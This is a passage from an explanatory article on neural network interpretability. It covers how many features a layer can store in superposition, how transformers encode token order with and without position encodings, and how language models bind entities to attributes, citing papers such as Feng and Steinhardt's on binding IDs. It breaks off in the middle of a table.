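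An example from Shi and colleagues shows that a nonlinear decoder can recover much more of a feature than a linear one can. Suppose a single number, h, has to represent two features, each of which is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other. Let h be 1 if only the first is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. A nonlinear decoder can estimate the first feature as h when h is positive and as 0 otherwise. This is wrong only when both features are present, which happens once in 10,000 inputs, and it accounts for about 99% of the first feature's variance. A linear decoder accounts for only 50%, however rare the features are. If it raises its estimate at h = 1, it has to lower it by the same amount at h = −1, even though the first feature is only absent there. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes such features as in non-linear superposition.

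Non-linear readers can use methods from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a small number of measurements. Here the list is the m strengths, and the measurements are the d entries of h(x). If m is larger than d, many lists fit the measurements. A standard method picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours lists with few active features. With suitable directions, such as random ones, this method exactly recovers every combination of k active features when d is of order k·log(m/k).

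The directions matter. Three vectors of equal length in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, are as far apart as three can be, but they add up to zero. If each vector represents a feature, it is impossible to tell from their sum whether all three features are on at equal strength or none are.

Reading features out linearly requires far more dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that for m features, k of them active at once, order k²·log m dimensions are enough and order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary. For m = 1,000,000 and k = 20, the formulas give the following values.

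| Reader | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, sufficient | k·ln(m/k) | 216 |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/ln k)·ln(m/k) | 1,445 |
| Linear, sufficient | k²·ln m | 5,526 |

These figures show how the requirements grow. They are not actual layer widths, because the formulas leave out constant factors, including the effect of the tolerance ε. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the non-linear requirement and roughly quadruples the linear one. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports experiments in which non-linear recovery became nearly perfect at about twice the value of the first formula, which would be around 430 dimensions here.

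### Where the square comes from

The proof that k²·log m dimensions are enough uses m random sign vectors, scaled to length 1, with each serving as both fᵢ and pᵢ. The reading for a feature is then its strength plus at most k errors, one for each active feature that overlaps with it. If no overlap exceeds ε/k, the total error cannot exceed ε. Two random vectors overlap by about 1/√d, and a standard probability bound shows that all pairs stay below ε/k once d reaches about 4k²·ln(m)/ε². The k is squared because making the overlap k times smaller requires k² times as many dimensions.

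The lower bound has to hold for every choice of vectors, since a different choice might do better. The dot products pᵢ·fⱼ form an m × m matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to detect its own feature. But its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. Noga Alon proved that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. So if d is too small, some pair of features interferes by more than ε/k.

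One such pair is not enough to make the code fail, but the same theorem applies to every sufficiently large subset of the features. In a graph with a point for each feature and a line between every two that interfere, every large group of points therefore contains at least one line. Turán's theorem then implies that the graph has many lines in total, so some probe must interfere with at least 2k other features. At least k of the resulting errors have the same sign. If k of those features are active and no others are, their errors add up to a reading above ε in size for a feature that is absent.

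The lower bound still applies if the linear reader adds a constant to its score and sets negative results to zero, as many network units do. This step never reverses the order of two scores, so if it separates inputs that have a feature from inputs that don't, a threshold on the original score would too.

The length needed here grows with the square of k, whereas a linear reader needed a length proportional to k in the calculation for algebraic codes. The shorter length is enough for typical combinations of random items, because some errors are positive and some negative, so k of them add up to only about √k times the size of one. The square is needed to guarantee that every combination can be read, including the rare ones in which all the errors point the same way.

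Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that if the directions are random and the set of active features doesn't depend on them, order k·log m dimensions are enough for a linear reader to succeed with high probability, where m is the number of features and k is the number active. With a million features, 20 active ones and a tolerance of ½, Vompa's bound gives a 99% chance of success at about 3,060 dimensions if there is no other noise. The random construction in the proof by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng needs about 88,000 dimensions to cover every combination of active features.

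The smaller figure is probably more relevant, since a network mostly processes ordinary inputs. But the directions learned in training aren't random. As Vompa notes, "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions, so that each strengthens the reading of the other. This helps with most texts but is misleading when the text is about Christmas in July.

### Two directions for one feature

Linear accessibility only requires that pᵢ·fᵢ is close to 1 and that pᵢ·fⱼ is close to 0 for every other feature j. The representation vector fᵢ and the probe vector pᵢ don't have to be the same, and the representation vectors don't have to be at right angles to one another. In the tensor product example, the role vectors for agent, (1, 0), and patient, (1, 1), are only 45 degrees apart, but they can be read without error using the unbinding vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1), which are probe vectors.

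*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* takes this much further. Start with nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ of length 1, one for each feature, plus two more called a and b. Then set

fᵢ = cᵢ + 3a and pᵢ = cᵢ + 3b

The representation vectors are now only about 26 degrees apart, because they share a large component along a. The probe vectors are just as close together, because they share a large component along b. Yet each feature's probe is about 84 degrees from its own representation vector. The probes still work because a and b are nearly perpendicular to each other and to everything else, so the large components hardly affect pᵢ·fⱼ.

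This arrangement is an extreme case. It uses long vectors and, in the proof, 256 times as many dimensions to keep the errors small. If all the vectors have length 1 and the error tends to zero, each probe vector must line up with its representation vector. But a trained network's vectors may not have length 1.

"The direction of a feature" can therefore mean the vector that is present in h(x) when the feature is active, or the vector that reads the feature out. In the example with two roles, adding the agent's feature vector, (1, 0), to an activation vector raises the agent reading by 1 and leaves the patient reading unchanged. Adding the agent's probe vector, (1, −1), raises the agent reading by 2 and lowers the patient reading by 1. The difference between these two kinds of vector also explains why sparse autoencoders, which search for features without labels, often learn different weights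 for reading a feature and for writing it back.

### What the bounds leave open

The upper bounds show that some choice of directions would let a layer store a huge number of features, but not that training finds one. Shi and colleagues review several experiments in which small networks trained to compress known features did share dimensions among them. When features were rare enough, the networks represented some in their own dimension, combined others in shared dimensions and dropped the rest. Which features they kept depended on how rare each one was and how much the training objective rewarded it, and a formula that contains only k, m and d includes neither factor.

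A unit that responds to several unrelated features is weak evidence that a layer represents more features than it has units. If two features each have their own unit, rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles and the two units still represent only two features. Mixed responses can also arise in networks that have enough units to give every feature its own.

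Even if a layer stores many features, the next layer may be able to compute little from them. Each unit in the next layer is in effect one linear probe followed by a simple non-linear step, so that layer has only as many probes as units. For one family of logical tasks, Shi and colleagues report that the number of new features a network of fixed depth can compute grows more slowly than the square of its width, while the number it can store grows exponentially.

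The bounds also can't be used to identify which features a layer stores, because the theorems assume that all the feature directions are known in advance. A feature may still be present even if a linear probe fails to find it, since a network with several layers can decode features non-linearly.

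## How do networks come to encode order?

An algebraic code represents order because its designer chose an operation that encodes it. Nobody chooses such an operation for a trained network, but some architectures apply a suitable one even before training. In recurrent networks, this operation is the update at each step. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, it comes from a rule about which words can influence which others.

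### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps updating a single hidden state. In the simplest, linear version, the state after item t is

hₜ = W hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ

Here xₜ is the item, the matrix V turns it into a vector, and the matrix W transforms the previous state. If the state starts at zero, three items give

h₃ = V x₃ + W V x₂ + W² V x₁

The last item is not multiplied by W, the one before it is multiplied once, and the first is multiplied twice. The power of W works like a position role, with positions counted back from the end. If W is a fixed shuffle of the entries, this is the permutation code for sequences, with the items in reverse order.

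For example, let dog = (1, 0) and man = (0, 1), and let W be a quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x).

| Sequence | Final state |
|---|---|
| dog, dog | (1, 1) |
| dog, man | (0, 2) |
| man, dog | (0, 0) |
| man, man | (−1, 1) |

All four states differ, and linear functions can recover which word came first and which came last. The two entries add up to 2 if "dog" came first and to 0 if "man" did. The second entry minus the first is 2 if "man" came last and 0 if "dog" did.

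If W were the identity matrix, the state would be a plain sum and the order would be lost. A quarter turn also fails on longer sequences, because four turns bring a vector back to where it started, so an item from four steps ago has the same tag as the latest one. Frady and colleagues therefore require that W preserve the size of a vector and that the powers of W take a long time to repeat. A random rotation in many dimensions meets both requirements. To find the item from K steps ago, they apply the inverse of W to the state K times and compare the result with the codebook, so even the decoder needs no training.

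If inputs kept arriving, such a state would fill up with crosstalk. A W that also shrinks the state prevents this by making older items fade. Suppose each item is a vector of 1,000 random signs, and at each step W shuffles the state's entries and multiplies them by 0.9. The crosstalk then levels off at about what five full-strength items would cause. An item from ten steps ago still has a signal nearly five times the noise, but after twenty steps the ratio is only 1.7.

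Training still has to find item vectors that suit the task, a useful rate of forgetting and a way to use what the state contains. Who bit whom depends on grammar, but a power of W records only how long ago a word came, so training may also have to find other roles. Most recurrent networks also apply a non-linear function at each step, so the state no longer splits neatly into one term per item. Experiments have to test whether some role scheme still fits it.

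An update rule that looks recurrent doesn't always record order. Linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism in transformers, keeps a matrix S and updates it by

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ ⊗ kₜ

where vₜ and kₜ are two vectors computed from item t. This is a tensor product code in which each item supplies its own role. But as Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, points out, the previous state passes through unchanged, as if W were the identity. A single layer of this kind therefore adds no order tag.

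### Attention and the causal mask

A transformer processes all the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) in parallel. In an attention layer, each token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, all computed from its activation vector. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer's output for that token is the weighted average of the value vectors.

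The attention calculation does not depend on a token's position. If the tokens change places, each one still has the same scores and the same average, and the rest of the layer processes every token separately. Without position information, "dog" therefore has the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". The usual remedy is a position encoding, such as a vector for each position that is added to the token's own vector.

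Language models that predict the next token also have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The mask stops the model from attending to the tokens it is being trained to predict, but it also breaks the symmetry between token orders. Irie compares the sequences *abc* and *bac*. To put numbers on the comparison, let *a* be 18 and *b* and *c* be 0, and suppose each layer replaces a token's value with the average of the values it can attend to.

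| Sequence | Input | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* | 18, 0, 0 | 18, 9, 6 | 18, 13.5, 11 |
| *bac* | 0, 18, 0 | 0, 9, 6 | 0, 4.5, 5 |

After one layer, the final token has the value 6 in both cases, because it has averaged the same three numbers. But the earlier tokens have averaged different numbers, and the second layer averages those results, so the final values are 11 and 5. Distinguishing the two orders at the last position therefore takes two masked layers. Irie notes that researchers who trained deep language models without position encodings knew this by 2019, and that later papers rediscovered it.

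The mask can also supply a token's position as a number. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proves this for text that begins with a special start token. The proof uses weights that make all the keys identical, so the token at position t gives each of the t tokens it can attend to a weight of 1/t. The start token's value is 1 and all other values are 0, so the output is 1/t, which the next part of the layer can convert into t. Later layers can subtract one position from another to get distances.

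The construction needs the start token, or something else that makes the tokens differ. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that if every token is the same, a transformer without position encodings gives the same output at every position, because the average of identical vectors doesn't depend on how many there are.

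The signal also fades quickly. 1/t falls by about 0.009 between positions 10 and 11, but by only 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) treats this signal as weaker than an explicit positional encoding. In its experiments, models without positional encodings did poorly at finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next.

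### Position without position encodings

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training produces them. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on a large collection of English text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Without positional encodings, the largest model reached 13.10, compared with 13.05 with a learned vector for each position and 12.51 with the best encoding they tried. The causal mask made it possible to do this well without encodings. Models that fill in missing words have no causal mask, and one of these had a perplexity of 147 without encodings and about 4 with them.

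Haviv and colleagues trained a small non-linear probe on each layer to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023. At the first layer the probe did no better than chance, but by the middle of the network it was about as accurate as a probe on the model with learned position vectors. When they shuffled the text before a chosen token, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. The shuffling test shows that the model depends on order, but not that it depends on the absolute position the probe recovered.

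In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) froze a transformer with random weights, gave it random vectors instead of words, and trained only a probe to predict position. In sequences of 512, the probe's average error was below the 128 places you would get by always guessing the middle, and it fell as they added layers. A position probe can therefore succeed on a network that has learned nothing, so a probe's success does not by itself show that a network learned the information the probe finds.

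In their explanation, the small random weights keep all the attention scores close to zero, so each token gives nearly equal weight to every position it can attend to. The output at position m is then roughly an average of m unrelated vectors, and its variance falls as 1/m. The variance falls more slowly at later positions, which fits Haviv and colleagues' finding that their probe was less accurate late in the sequence. In a trained model, the variance in the lowest layer still followed the 1/m curve, but higher layers departed from it.

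Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, proposed a different signal, the similarity between neighbours. The tokens at positions 10 and 11 average almost the same set of vectors, so their outputs point in similar directions, while the output at position 20 is less similar to both. They scored each layer by how often the nearer of two tokens had the more similar vector, which would be about 0.5 by chance. They tested six-layer transformers on four small tasks, such as adding numbers and reversing a string of digits. The score was at least 0.97 in every layer before training and ranged from 0.76 to 0.99 afterwards.

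### Do these explanations compete?

In an untrained network they don't, because all three signals come from the same average. Suppose that attention is uniform and that the value vectors v₁, v₂, … have length 1 and are at right angles, as random vectors nearly are. The output at position n is then aₙ = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n. If m is no larger than n, the outputs at positions m and n have m vectors in common, with a weight of 1/m in one and 1/n in the other. Their dot product is

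aₘ·aₙ = m · (1/m) · (1/n) = 1/n

Setting m = n gives the squared length of the output, 1/n, which is the shrinking variance. Setting m = 1 compares the output with the first token's value vector and gives the 1/t of the start-token construction. Dividing by the lengths of both outputs gives a cosine of √(m/n), which is higher for neighbouring positions (0.95 for positions 10 and 11) than for positions further apart (0.71 for positions 10 and 20).

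The explanations can conflict about which signal a trained network keeps and uses. When Zuo and colleagues applied their score to the variance instead, it fell as low as 0.43 in trained models, and probes that used similarity beat probes that used variance in almost every layer. This suggests that similarity is the more durable signal, at least for inputs of about twenty tokens. But Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that neither signal is precise enough to explain how their models solve the tasks perfectly. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns and found that models trained without encodings most resembled models with one particular encoding of relative distance. This doesn't identify the signal, because a network could turn any of the three signals into distances.

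Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the mask produces a preference for early tokens rather than imitating a position encoding. In their account, this preference grows with depth because early tokens influence later ones both directly and through the tokens in between. In the *abc* example, the first token contributes a third of the final token's value after one layer, 61% after two and 79% after three.

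To test this, Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks to look up a label in a list of eight items, where the right item was always the first or the last. Networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends, while those with only the mask learned to favour only the first item. The researchers argue that the mask-only networks would have learned to favour both ends if the mask could replace any position encoding. This is good evidence about what small networks learn, but weak evidence against the start-token construction, because the sequences had no start token and the attention layers lacked the non-linear step that converts 1/t into t.

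Position encodings may matter mostly because they help a network learn faster. Gelberg and colleagues show that token vectors start out almost identical, so without encodings attention stays close to uniform and training changes it slowly. In their experiment, a model with encodings did better than one without them throughout training on 16 billion tokens. When they removed the encodings seven-eighths of the way through and then finished training, the model caught up with the one that kept its encodings and beat the one that never had any.

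The causal mask provides information about position even in models with positional encodings. Many current models use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys so that position affects each score only through the distance between two tokens. But softmax divides by a sum over all visible tokens, and because the mask hides later tokens, that sum has more terms later in the text. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found traces of absolute position in the attention of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, mostly within the first 25 tokens. By removing the mask, they estimated that it caused between 49% and 80% of the effect at the first five positions. These figures are approximate because the models were always trained with a mask.

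### Counting the characters in a line

A language model may also need to track its position in characters. Much of its training text has lines of limited width, so predicting the next token includes predicting when a line will end. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier commercial model from Anthropic, predicts these line breaks. In their main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has reached 42, which leaves eight. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model correctly starts a new line. If the next word is "tin" instead, the model stays on the same line.

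The model receives tokens without labels giving their lengths. It has to count the characters so far in the current line, work out the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word. To study the count, Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve rather than in a single direction. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. A linear probe on an early layer still accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count, for the same reason that you can work out how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase from their height alone.

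One reason for the curve is that many counts are hard to tell apart along a straight line. To keep 150 counts distinguishable along a single direction, a network would need a very long vector for the largest. Transformers also rescale their vectors between steps, which would remove most of the differences in length. Giving each count its own dimension would solve this but take 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions is a compromise that keeps nearby counts similar and distant ones mostly distinct.

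The other reason is that a curve makes comparison easy. If the count i and the line width k lie on a circle at angles iθ and kθ, their dot product is cos((k − i)θ), which is highest when they are equal. Rotating the count by 5θ moves the peak to the point where five characters remain. If i and k were each a number along one direction, multiplying them would give i·k, which has no peak when the two are close.

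Some of the model's attention heads, the parts of a layer that each compute their own attention weights, do something similar on the real curve. When the count is slightly below the line width, these heads give a large weight to the previous newline. One such head couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together cover the whole range. Near its end, the network represents the space left and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single linear threshold can largely separate lines that should break from lines that shouldn't.

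Many attention heads together compute the count. The important heads in the first layer use the previous newline as a reference point, much as the 1/t construction uses the start token. They estimate how many tokens have passed since the newline, multiply by about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads account for 93% of the variation in the count, and heads in the second layer refine the estimate.

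Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the model by erasing the six dimensions from an early layer. This greatly worsened its predictions when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for other counts, and the prediction of a newline changed accordingly, even when they changed only the six dimensions. This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because it shows that the model's output depends on the curve.

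Their account of the heads also led to a way of inducing errors in the model. In records of code changes, the characters "@@" can mark a point from which to start counting, and some of the counting heads attend to them as they would to a newline. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of a newline. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of those that severely disrupted the prediction were also associated with code.

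The researchers began with one-dimensional linear probes and interventions, rather than by looking for a curve, and made little progress. They had not yet separated the character count from the line width, and didn't expect the width to appear only at newline tokens. An unsupervised search for features gave them better candidates, including ten that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. The features were still confusing until the researchers tested them on text whose line widths they controlled.

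## How do language models bind things to their attributes?

Besides order, a language model has to track which things belong together. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. These pairings are new, so the weights can't contain them, and the model has to record them in its activation vectors as it reads. Feng and Steinhardt proposed in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) that the model does this by adding matching tags to the two members of each pair.

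### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt call the people entities, the countries attributes and the tags binding IDs. Their mechanism has four steps:

1. The model forms a tag for each pair. The first pair's tag is the same whether the pair is Alice and France or Carol and Italy.
2. It adds the first tag to Alice's activation vector and the second to Bob's.
3. It adds the first tag to the vector for France and the second to the vector for Thailand.
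4. When a question asks about Bob, it looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's, and answers "Bangkok".

Each tag is a pair of vectors, sₖ for the entity and tₖ for the attribute, so the vector for Bob is roughly Bob + s₂ and the vector for Thailand is roughly Thailand + t₂.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this with activation patching, which means replacing activation vectors from one input with those from another and observing how the output changes. Most of their experiments used LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta.

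The researchers first tested factorisability, the prediction that a country's vectors contain its identity and its tag but nothing about its partner. Suppose another text begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. If they replace the vectors for France with those for Italy, the model should answer "Rome" for Alice, because Italy also has the first tag, and its answer for Bob shouldn't change. It did behave this way. When they replaced the vectors of both members of the first pair, the model gave the new answer for the new person and had almost no preference when asked about the old one.

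Feng and Steinhardt also tested position independence, the prediction that the model matches tags wherever they are in the text. LLaMA's rotary encodings apply position inside the attention calculation, so they could make the model treat Alice's vectors as if they were in Bob's place, and the reverse. Swapping the two people's positions hardly changed the answers, but swapping the countries' positions had a small effect, because the model became more likely to answer either question with whichever country seemed to come later. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a separate bias and correct for it when they calculate accuracy.

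The most direct test swaps the tags themselves. Subtracting the first country's average vector over 500 texts from the second's gives an estimate of t₂ − t₁, because the countries' identities average out. Adding this difference to France's vectors and subtracting it from Thailand's swaps their tags. The same method works for the people.

| Tags swapped | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
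|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Guessing between the two cities would give an accuracy of 0.5, so a score near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of tags made them match again and restored the right answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

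The model can also use tags it didn't produce. Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between two pairs' tags, then added new tags made from weighted sums of real ones. The model could answer correctly again if the new tags were far enough apart, but its accuracy stayed near 50% if they were close together.

Tags also transfer between tasks. In texts with three people and three countries, accuracy was 0.88 with tags from the same task and 0.71 with tags from a task about coloured shapes. Random vectors gave about 0.3, which is chance. Tags from texts that list all the people before all the countries gave 0.87, so a tag doesn't just mark which sentence a word is in.

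Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, and it was more reliable in larger models. They found an exception in a multiple-choice task, where a model had to link letters such as A and C to the options "Positive" and "Negative". They copied the vectors from the end of each option into a text that had the same options but with the letters exchanged. This alone almost completely changed the model's answers, so the vectors must have contained the letter itself and not just a tag. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

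### Why addition is enough

It may seem surprising that addition works here, since adding vectors was what caused the binding problem in the first place. The difference is that a transformer keeps a separate activation vector for each token. If it added the four tagged vectors together, the pairing would be lost:

(Alice + s₁) + (France + t₁) + (Bob + s₂) + (Thailand + t₂)

= (Alice + s₁) + (Thailand + t₁) + (Bob + s₂) + (France + t₂)

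The first line puts Alice in France and the second puts her in Thailand, but the sums are equal. Binding by outer product would avoid this ambiguity. France ⊗ t₁ + Thailand ⊗ t₂ differs from Thailand ⊗ t₁ + France ⊗ t₂ by (France − Thailand) ⊗ (t₁ − t₂), which is zero only if the two countries or the two tags have the same vector. A transformer doesn't need the outer product because each token already has its own slot, and the tag only has to mark which slots belong together.

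Attention can match the tags. Suppose an attention head turns Bob's tag into the query (0, 5), and the tags on France and Thailand into the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores are 0 and 5, and softmax converts them into weights of about 0.7% and 99.3%, so almost everything the head copies comes from Thailand. The vectors s₂ and t₂ don't need to be similar, because the model computes queries and keys with different weights.

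### What the tags record

The tags seem mainly to record order of mention. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this as a common finding. Middle layers represent whether an entity came first, second or third, whatever the entity is, and later layers pass this information to the final token, where the model produces its answer. This is compatible with position independence, because a vector that contains the tag for "second pair" keeps that tag when a researcher moves the vector elsewhere. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) finds that the first fact, second fact and so on have the same addresses across different texts, and that these addresses form early in pretraining.

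A single number isn't enough if each entity has several attributes. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. Berlin belongs to the second person and the second relation. In a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, a linear map with two to five dimensions recovered the person's number and the relation's number almost perfectly, and the attributes formed a rough grid with people along one side and relations along the other.

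Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for a word such as "Berlin" around the grid. The model's score for Berlin as the answer was highest when the vector was in its own cell and fell as the vector moved away. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

The relation number seems to follow the order in which relations first appear in the text. When the researchers shuffled the attributes of later people, a map fitted to the shuffled texts still accounted for about 80% of the variation in the original ones. But relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar coordinates, so the grid reflects more than order. All the texts were synthetic, and the study doesn't explain how the model computes the grid.

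### Three ways to find the answer

Order of mention works well for two or three pairs but poorly for long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups, such as a person and a drink. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, all of them on two tasks and two of them on all ten. They found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer, and they separated these with pairs of texts like this one:

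| Text | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Other | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

The researchers copied the final token's vector from the other text into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The model's new answer depends on what that vector contains.

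| Retrieval | Content of the vector | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

If the patch has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

Lexical retrieval is the most intuitive of the three, but it can't answer "Who loves tea?" Tokens can only attend to earlier ones, so the vector for "Tim" contains nothing about the tea mentioned later. But the vector for "tea" can contain a pointer to "Tim". This pointer is copied to the word "tea" in the question and then to the final token, which uses it to find "Tim".

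To distinguish such a pointer from the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the other text so that its answer was "cod", a word that doesn't appear in the original. Patching at the same layer as before did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier vector therefore held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original text, and the later one held the answer.

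When a list had 20 groups, positional retrieval almost completely determined the answer at the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, so the positional signal was still present but imprecise. The lexical and reflexive signals were much more precise. Models relied mostly on the reflexive signal when the question asked for the first item in a group, on the lexical signal for the last item, and on both for an item in between.

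Padding shorter lists with filler sentences hardly changed the pattern, so the number of groups mattered more than the length of the text. Part of the reason may be that the tags of later facts crowd together, as *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* reports. Feng and Steinhardt had already found that models confuse tags that are close together. But this crowding doesn't explain why the end of the list is easy again.

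Gur-Arieh and colleagues also built a formula to predict the probability of each of the 20 possible answers after a patch. It adds a bell curve around the positional group to a spike at the lexical group and another at the reflexive group. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its predictions scored 0.95. Putting all the probability on the positional group scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. But this understates how well position predicts the answer, because it gives nearby groups no probability. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, so order of mention still explains a good deal of the model's behavior.

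In ordinary text all three signals usually point to the same answer, so the researchers had to create cases where they conflict. When around 500 tokens of filler text separated the groups, the lexical signal was weaker, and the positional signal almost vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this may explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. The balance between the signals also varies between models, and *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) links it to the choice of position encoding.

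Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found two of these signals, order of mention and the object's identity, inside individual attention heads. They gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of nine objects in nine boxes and studied the heads that attend to the right box. In the queries and keys, order of mention usually took up two or three dimensions and the object's identity nine or ten. Swapping either signal between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. The two signals explained only part of the attention scores.

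### Heads that work with variables

A model may also need to bind tokens to the variables of a rule. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern and the start of a third, such as "hen cup hen", "fog jar fog" and "pin map". These examples follow the rule ABA, so the answer is "pin". Under the other rule, ABB, it would be "map". The tokens were random, so the model couldn't rely on words that often occur together, yet it was 95% accurate.

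Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head that work in sequence:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, replace tokens with variables. At the second "hen", such a head attends to the first "hen" but copies its place in the example rather than its identity. The result is a tag for "same as the first token", which is what A means in this pattern.
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the last token of each finished example. Both of these have the tag for A, so the heads predict that A comes next.
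- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, look for the token that A stands for in the unfinished example, and copy "pin".

To find the first two kinds of head, the researchers compared examples such as "hen cup hen" and "cup hen hen". Both end in "hen", but "hen" is variable A in the first and variable B in the second, so patching at that token can transfer the variable without changing the word. Patching at the end of each example changed the answer in early layers, and patching at the end of the prompt changed it in middle layers. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the two tokens in the unfinished example.

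They also removed heads, starting with those that had the largest effect. For each of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the least important heads from the same layers instead, it reached zero only after they had removed almost all the heads in the model.

The variables aren't completely abstract. The outputs of the first two kinds of head were more similar when the tokens were the same, so the tag for A contains some information about the word it stands for. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why a model's reasoning can depend on the subject matter even when the logic is the same.

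They see their results as support for Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that this kind of reasoning needs symbols, but also as evidence that nobody has to build the symbols in. The heads seem to solve the problem of the two Johns, since the same token can be A in one example and B in the next.

### Why does training produce this?

Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, whatever method it uses. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) found that a transformer trained on short programs learned to use its activation vectors as addressable memory, with specialised attention heads moving information between them. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on two tasks to investigate which conditions lead to such a solution.

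In one task, each prompt gives a complete example of the rule ABA or ABB, then the first two tokens of another example. In the other, a binding task, each prompt gives two pairs and a question, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The actual prompts used arbitrary tokens. Most of the networks had the same design as GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers.

Their main measure, the flip rate, works much like Feng and Steinhardt's tag swap. For the first task, they averaged the activation vectors at the third token over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB prompts made from the same tokens. The difference between the two averages represents the change of rule. They added this difference to the activations for new ABA prompts at every layer, and subtracted it for ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the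 other rule's answer. A high rate means the network represents the rule the same way for different tokens and uses it to produce the answer.

| What varied | Less diverse | More diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
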